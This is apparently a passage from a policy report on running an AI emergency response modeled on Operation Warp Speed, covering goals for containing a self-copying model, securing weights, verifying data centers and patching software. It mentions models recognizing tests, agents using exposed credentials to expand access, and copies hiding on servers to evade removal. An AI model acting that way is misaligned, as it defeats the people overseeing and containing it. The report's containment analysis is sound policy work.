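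The United States could adopt parts of China's system without giving anyone new powers. It could add AI incidents to its national emergency plans, agree on severity levels that companies and agencies both use, and require a review after every serious incident. Chinese officials would have much the same trouble as American officials in finding copies of an AI system abroad, so the two governments have a reason to set up an emergency line between the people who would run a response.

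## Could it work without one measurable goal?

The best reason to think the Warp Speed model doesn't fit may be that an AI command would have no equivalent to Warp Speed's count of doses. After weeks of removing copies of an AI system from computers at home and abroad, a commander would have to tell the president whether the work was finished, without any such number to base the answer on.

### The case against

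Everyone involved in Warp Speed knew what a COVID-19 vaccine was supposed to do. In June 2020 the FDA said it expected a vaccine to be at least 50 percent effective. The companies could test this by giving some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then comparing how many in each group fell ill. Once a vaccine had passed, the government could measure progress by counting doses.

"The AI is under control" is a much harder claim to check. Experts don't agree on what loss of control means, and control has no natural unit of measurement. A model that behaves well in ten thousand tests may still behave badly in the next situation, particularly if it can recognize a test. Kraprayoon (2025) points out in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* that as AI systems grow, they develop abilities and ways of reasoning that researchers cannot predict. Kraprayoon thinks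 the government could promise to buy technologies with clear milestones, such as secure computing clusters for training large models. Control itself has no such milestones, so nobody could write a similar purchase contract for it.

Without one measurable goal, each agency in a joint command could say it had done its part while the danger remained, and Congress would not know whether to keep paying. Worse, officials could hold on to emergency powers for years because nobody could prove that the emergency was over. The Super Intelligence Force already has a mild version of this problem. Trump announced it without outlining any specific actions, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

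### Counting doses was misleading too

This argument slightly overstates how much Warp Speed's numerical goal helped. Trump, Slaoui and Alex Azar, the health secretary, had repeatedly promised to vaccinate 20 million Americans by December 31, 2020, according to S&P Global. By December 30, the government had distributed about 12.4 million doses, but only about 2.8 million people, 14 percent of the target, had received a first shot. The dose and vaccination counts come from GAO's *Vaccine Distribution, Supply Chain, Testing Still Present Challenges in Federal Pandemic Response* (2021).

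Slow reporting explains some of the gap, since clinics could take up to three days to report a shot. But some clinics were also on reduced holiday hours, and federal officials had left the last stage to overstretched local health departments and hospitals, according to Axios' *U.S. set to end 2020 with just over 3 million vaccine doses* (2020). Doses protect people only after they are given, but Warp Speed's spokesman, quoted in KTVZ's *As year-end approaches, vaccine rollout remains woefully behind schedule*, said the program was on track to "allocate" 20 million first doses by the end of the month and would finish distributing them in January.

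Still, the government published both numbers, so the public could see the problem within days. By March 27, 2021, clinics had given 147.8 million of the 180.6 million doses distributed, or 82 percent, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). An AI command could also manage with an imperfect measure if it published a second one that tracked the harm more closely. It would be tempted to count only the warnings sent or software fixes released, but it would also need to count the hospitals that had installed the fixes.

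### Best-shot and weakest-link goals

A deeper difficulty is that success in an AI emergency may depend on the worst result instead of the best one. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described this difference for public goods, which are things that benefit a whole community. Economists had usually assumed that the community gets the sum of what its members contribute, but the paper considered two other rules. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when many people compete for one prize that would benefit everyone. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain.

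Developing a vaccine is close to a best-shot goal, because one success is enough. If each of six candidates has an independent 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 88 percent (1 − 0.7<sup>6</sup>). With twelve candidates, it is almost 99 percent. Warp Speed's six candidates were not fully independent, since they all trained the immune system to recognize the same viral protein and might have failed together if that had been the wrong target. But the program could succeed even if several candidates failed, and by March 2021 the FDA had authorized three of the six.

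Removing a self-copying AI system is a weakest-link goal, because missing a single copy means failure. Suppose responders must clear 1,000 machines and have a 99.9 percent chance of success on each. The chance that no copy survives is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 percent. To match the vaccine program's 88 percent, they could fail on only about one machine in 8,000. With 10,000 machines and the same 99.9 percent reliability, their chance of removing every copy would be about one in 22,000.

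Responders could search again. If a second search also had a 99.9 percent chance of catching whatever the first had missed on each machine, the chance of clearing all 1,000 would rise to about 99.9 percent. But a copy hidden well enough to survive the first search will probably survive a similar one, and it might also move to a clean machine between searches. The second search would help most if a different team used different methods while the machines stayed offline.

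Even then, nobody could observe that the last copy was gone. The goal could still be possible. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, more than two years after the last natural case, because health workers had kept looking and found nothing. But smallpox was easier to find because it causes an obvious rash and has no animal host, while a copy of a model could sit idle on a rented server for months without anyone noticing.

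Hirshleifer's distinction also affects how a commander should spend money. People are tempted to leave a best-shot goal to someone else, which is one reason the government had to pay for vaccines. They have more reason to do their share when the goal is weakest-link, since one person's failure can waste everyone else's work. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters.

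However, some people will be less able or willing to contribute. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's rules to computer security. If participants have different costs, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more join, because its security depends on whoever has the least to gain for the effort. Varian, an economist, proposes a legal remedy that sets a standard of care and holds people liable only if they fall below it. In an emergency, a commander would do better to send engineers to the small hospital or cloud company that can't meet the standard. Warp Speed did roughly the opposite, choosing the six most promising vaccine candidates and giving them more resources.

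### Four goals that a command could count

The command might choose a narrower goal than "control". A good goal should fit in a sentence and be hard for participants to game, and outsiders should be able to count progress toward it. Ideally, meeting it would also end the emergency. The table applies these tests to four possible goals, with vaccine doses for comparison. The ratings are rough judgments.

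| Goal | Fits in a sentence | Outsiders can count it | Hard to game | Ends the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine doses | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Only if people take them |
| Time to halt a named model | Yes | Yes, with access to the developer | Fairly, in unannounced drills | Only if no copies are elsewhere |
| Share of exposed systems patched | Yes | Partly | No, unless the list of systems is fixed | It can end a wave of attacks |
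| Share of large AI data centers accounted for | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Model weights secured against state thieves | Yes, with an agreed standard | Only people with security clearances | Fairly, with hostile testing | No, but it can prevent one |

The time it takes to halt a model is the easiest measure to use. The government could require every developer to stop a model on all known servers within, say, two hours of an order, and an inspector could time a drill. A developer might still halt the version named in the order while a nearly identical one keeps running. OpenAI did this by accident in July, so the order should cover a family of models. From a good result, the commander would learn only that the developer could stop its own copies.

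Accounting for known data centers would help the commander find the rest. But officials would need to know the total to calculate what share they had found. They could estimate it from chip sales. If manufacturers had sold ten million advanced chips and officials had located nine million, a million would be missing, perhaps in one secret data center or in thousands of ordinary offices. Owners could also stay below the threshold for a "large" data center by dividing their chips among several buildings.

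The remaining two goals would require large building programs, as would better ways of checking what data centers do. These programs would resemble Warp Speed more than an emergency response does, because the government would be paying people to produce something.

### A sprint to protect model weights

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has a plan for a "national AI security sprint" with a specific target, Security Level 5. This level, the highest on a scale from a RAND Corporation report on protecting model weights, is meant to stop attacks by the most capable governments. Level 2 would stop opportunistic professional hackers but not a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee. IFP wants the White House's National Security Council and science office to coordinate the Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, the intelligence agencies and the National Science Foundation for two to three years.

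The plan covers hardware, software, employees, buildings and shared security services. DARPA would find ways to replace insecure parts of programs without breaking the rest, while CISA would help design background checks and access rules. Engineers would also limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This limit could be especially useful because the files are so large that a thief would need longer to copy them, which would give staff more time to notice.

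The government would start with a feasibility study and small pilot data centers that could run models but not train them from scratch. It would then build full-scale centers, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and operate them with private partners, much as it does the Energy Department's laboratories. IFP suggests that the pilots could also serve as emergency facilities for models found after training to need much better protection. A commander could then store a dangerous model's weights there while investigators studied them.

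Hostile testing would be the plan's closest equivalent to a vaccine trial. Every three months, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, physically breaking in and tricking employees. Some testers would start with an employee's login. The companies would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly.

But passing these tests would be weaker evidence than a successful vaccine trial. Vaccine trials used the virus that people were actually catching, while a foreign spy service might try something the American testers hadn't thought of. Protecting model weights also requires defeating every attempt, since one theft is enough to fail. If a facility has an independent 95 percent chance of defeating each serious attempt, its chance of defeating twenty in a row is only about 36 percent.

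The sprint would still suit a joint command fairly well. It has a product, a rough deadline and work for both civilian and military agencies. Its main weakness as a Warp Speed project is that some of the technology isn't ready. IFP says no existing facility could make full use of frontier AI and also defend it against the best state hackers. Security tools would also do little good if nobody installed them, and the plan leaves open whether companies would have to use the results, since its purpose is to give the government the option.

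### Checking what data centers do

IFP's second proposal responds to a letter that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. They asked the government to support an international effort to build the means to "pace" automated AI research. IFP is cautious about slowing progress but thinks companies and countries need ways to check that others are keeping any agreement they make, so it wants CAISI and the AI industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium.

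The consortium would develop several methods. Devices in a data center could record its power use, which might let inspectors infer what kind of work the chips were doing. The chips could confirm some facts about their use without revealing company secrets. Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the work to see whether the results match. More unusually, a trusted AI system could examine confidential records, answer a narrow question such as whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. None of these methods is mature. By a count that IFP considers optimistic, barely 50 people in the world work on them.

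To speed this up, the consortium would offer prizes for solving well-defined problems. It would also ask AI and cloud companies to contribute test hardware, since an ideal cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. IFP also proposes a larger contest in which each team gets a small cluster of AI chips and signs mock agreements on how to use it. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. The program could then measure the share of violations that other teams detected, and weak methods would be more likely to fail visibly because teams would have a reason to cheat. The last step would be a working data center whose activities inspectors could fully verify.

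Inventing a verification method is a best-shot goal, so it makes sense to back several at once, as Warp Speed did with vaccines. Applying the method is a weakest-link goal, because a country could obey the rules in every declared data center and break them in a secret one. IFP therefore proposes that intelligence agencies look for large foreign data centers using satellite images, heat sensors and chip sales records, which it compares to tracking nuclear material. A joint command could reasonably promise to deliver a verification method by a certain date, but it shouldn't promise to find every data center.

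### Repairing software before attackers use it

The closest match to Warp Speed is a program to repair the software flaws that AI finds. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) call for such a program, an Operation Warp Speed for cyber defense. The title refers to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to its Mythos model so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The paper describes restricted access as a quarantine, which buys time but does not cure the disease.

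Fixing software flaws is now slower than finding them. WWT's *Fifty-five days is a long time in cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws across more than 1,000 open-source projects, but programmers had patched only 75 when Anthropic published its figures. Programmers have to test each patch carefully because a bad one can do great damage, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. Once a patch is ready, every hospital or water company that uses the software has to install it without interrupting its own work.

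Ee and Kraprayoon divide the job into three stages. Officials would first choose whom to help, starting with energy, water, transport and communications, and with software that many industries share. AI companies, security firms and national laboratories would then turn general models into tools for particular workplaces, testing them on simulated control systems before using them in a real power plant. Finally, engineers would go to hospitals, ports and utilities to install the tools. The government could promise to buy tools for its own networks if they met a set standard, much as it promised to buy vaccines. A federal health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on tools that automatically find and fix security flaws in hospital systems.

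IFP describes two larger projects. Operation Patchlight would be a three-year national effort to give defenders of critical infrastructure AI security tools and free computing power. The Great Refactor would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The Great Refactor is the closest thing to a vaccine in any of the plans, because it would protect against flaws nobody has found yet. Its organizers could count the lines translated, but they would have to weight them by importance so that people didn't start with code hardly anyone uses.

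The government has made a start with Gold Eagle, its Treasury-led clearinghouse. The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" but gave no numerical target. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle mostly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to fix first. In August CISA introduced a tool that identifies duplicate reports, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), which would also help with counting flaws, since several companies may report the same one.

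The percentage of known flaws fixed would be a poor target, though. If defenders had fixed 900 of 1,000 known flaws and AI then found another 1,000, their score would fall from 90 percent to 45 percent even though no one had done worse work. This already happens on a small scale. In October, customers of the networking product Citrix NetScaler were still dealing with recent flaws when they learned of another critical one (Jones, 2026, *CISA calls on Citrix NetScaler customers to patch as new flaws disclosed*).

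Companies may also improve the score by not reporting flaws. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that banks could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits by reporting flaws to Gold Eagle. A bank that never looked for flaws would appear safer than one that reported them all.

Speed would be a better measure. The government could publish a list of essential hospitals, utilities and banks and aim for 95 percent of them to take no more than, say, three days to fix any flaw that attackers are already using. Security researchers can partly check this from outside, since they already scan the internet for machines running vulnerable software. A time limit would also suit continuous repair, which OpenAI's *Defense Factory Playbook* recommends. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* calls the slower method of finding,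 disclosing and patching flaws one step at a time "fundamentally broken".

This goal is manageable because partial success is worth a lot. If 80 percent of hospitals fix a flaw, most of their patients are safer even though the other 20 percent of hospitals remain exposed. Vaccination worked similarly. Within each network, however, the weakest link still matters, because an intruder can get in through one neglected computer and then move to others. OpenAI's agents did something like this in July, using exposed credentials and several flaws in turn to expand their access.

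These programs assume more time than is likely to be available. IFP estimates that Chinese organizations will have wide access to a model with Mythos's abilities by the end of 2026, only weeks from now. Most assessments cited in CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* suggest that China either already has such models or will develop them in slightly less than a year. A three-year repair program would therefore finish too late to prevent the first attacks from models at that level. It could still reduce the damage from later attacks, and its first patches could go out long before the third year.

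### Setting new objectives every day

Emergency services often work without a single fixed numerical goal. American firefighters developed the Incident Command System in the 1970s, and federal agencies now use it for many kinds of disaster. For each "operational period", often 12 or 24 hours, the commander sets objectives such as keeping a wildfire west of a highway and evacuating a town by evening. At the end of the period, the commander checks what happened and writes a new plan.

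CISA's response to the SolarWinds attack worked similarly. CISA ordered agencies to disconnect the software, then spent the following weeks telling them how to update it and look for signs of intruders. It didn't need a general measure of national cybersecurity to know which agencies had disconnected.

The commander of an AI emergency response could do the same. The objective for the first four hours might be to stop a model on every server on the developer's list. The next day, responders might cancel all the credentials its agents had used and contact every organization they had entered. Later, responders could search a list of suspect machines twice, using different methods. An inspector could check each result, and the commander would learn of a failure within hours.

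This answers much of the objection. Warp Speed needed one main number because it was buying a product from six companies. The programs to secure weights or repair software would need something similar, but a commander trying to contain a model mainly needs to know what everyone should do next.

But commanders may be tempted to choose daily objectives they know they will meet, or to redefine the objectives afterward, as Warp Speed's spokesman did with the 20 million doses. An outside regulator should therefore see each set of objectives in advance and publish the results when it is safe.

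They also don't settle when the emergency is over. Firefighters can see smoke, find hot spots with thermal cameras and measure how much of a fire's edge they have surrounded, but the commander of an AI response may not know how far the model has spread. The best available answer is probably for Congress or the president to set a rule beforehand. For example, emergency powers could lapse after independent teams had searched for 30 days and found no sign of the model, and the president would have to give public reasons for renewing those powers. A copy might still survive, so ordinary agencies would have to keep looking.
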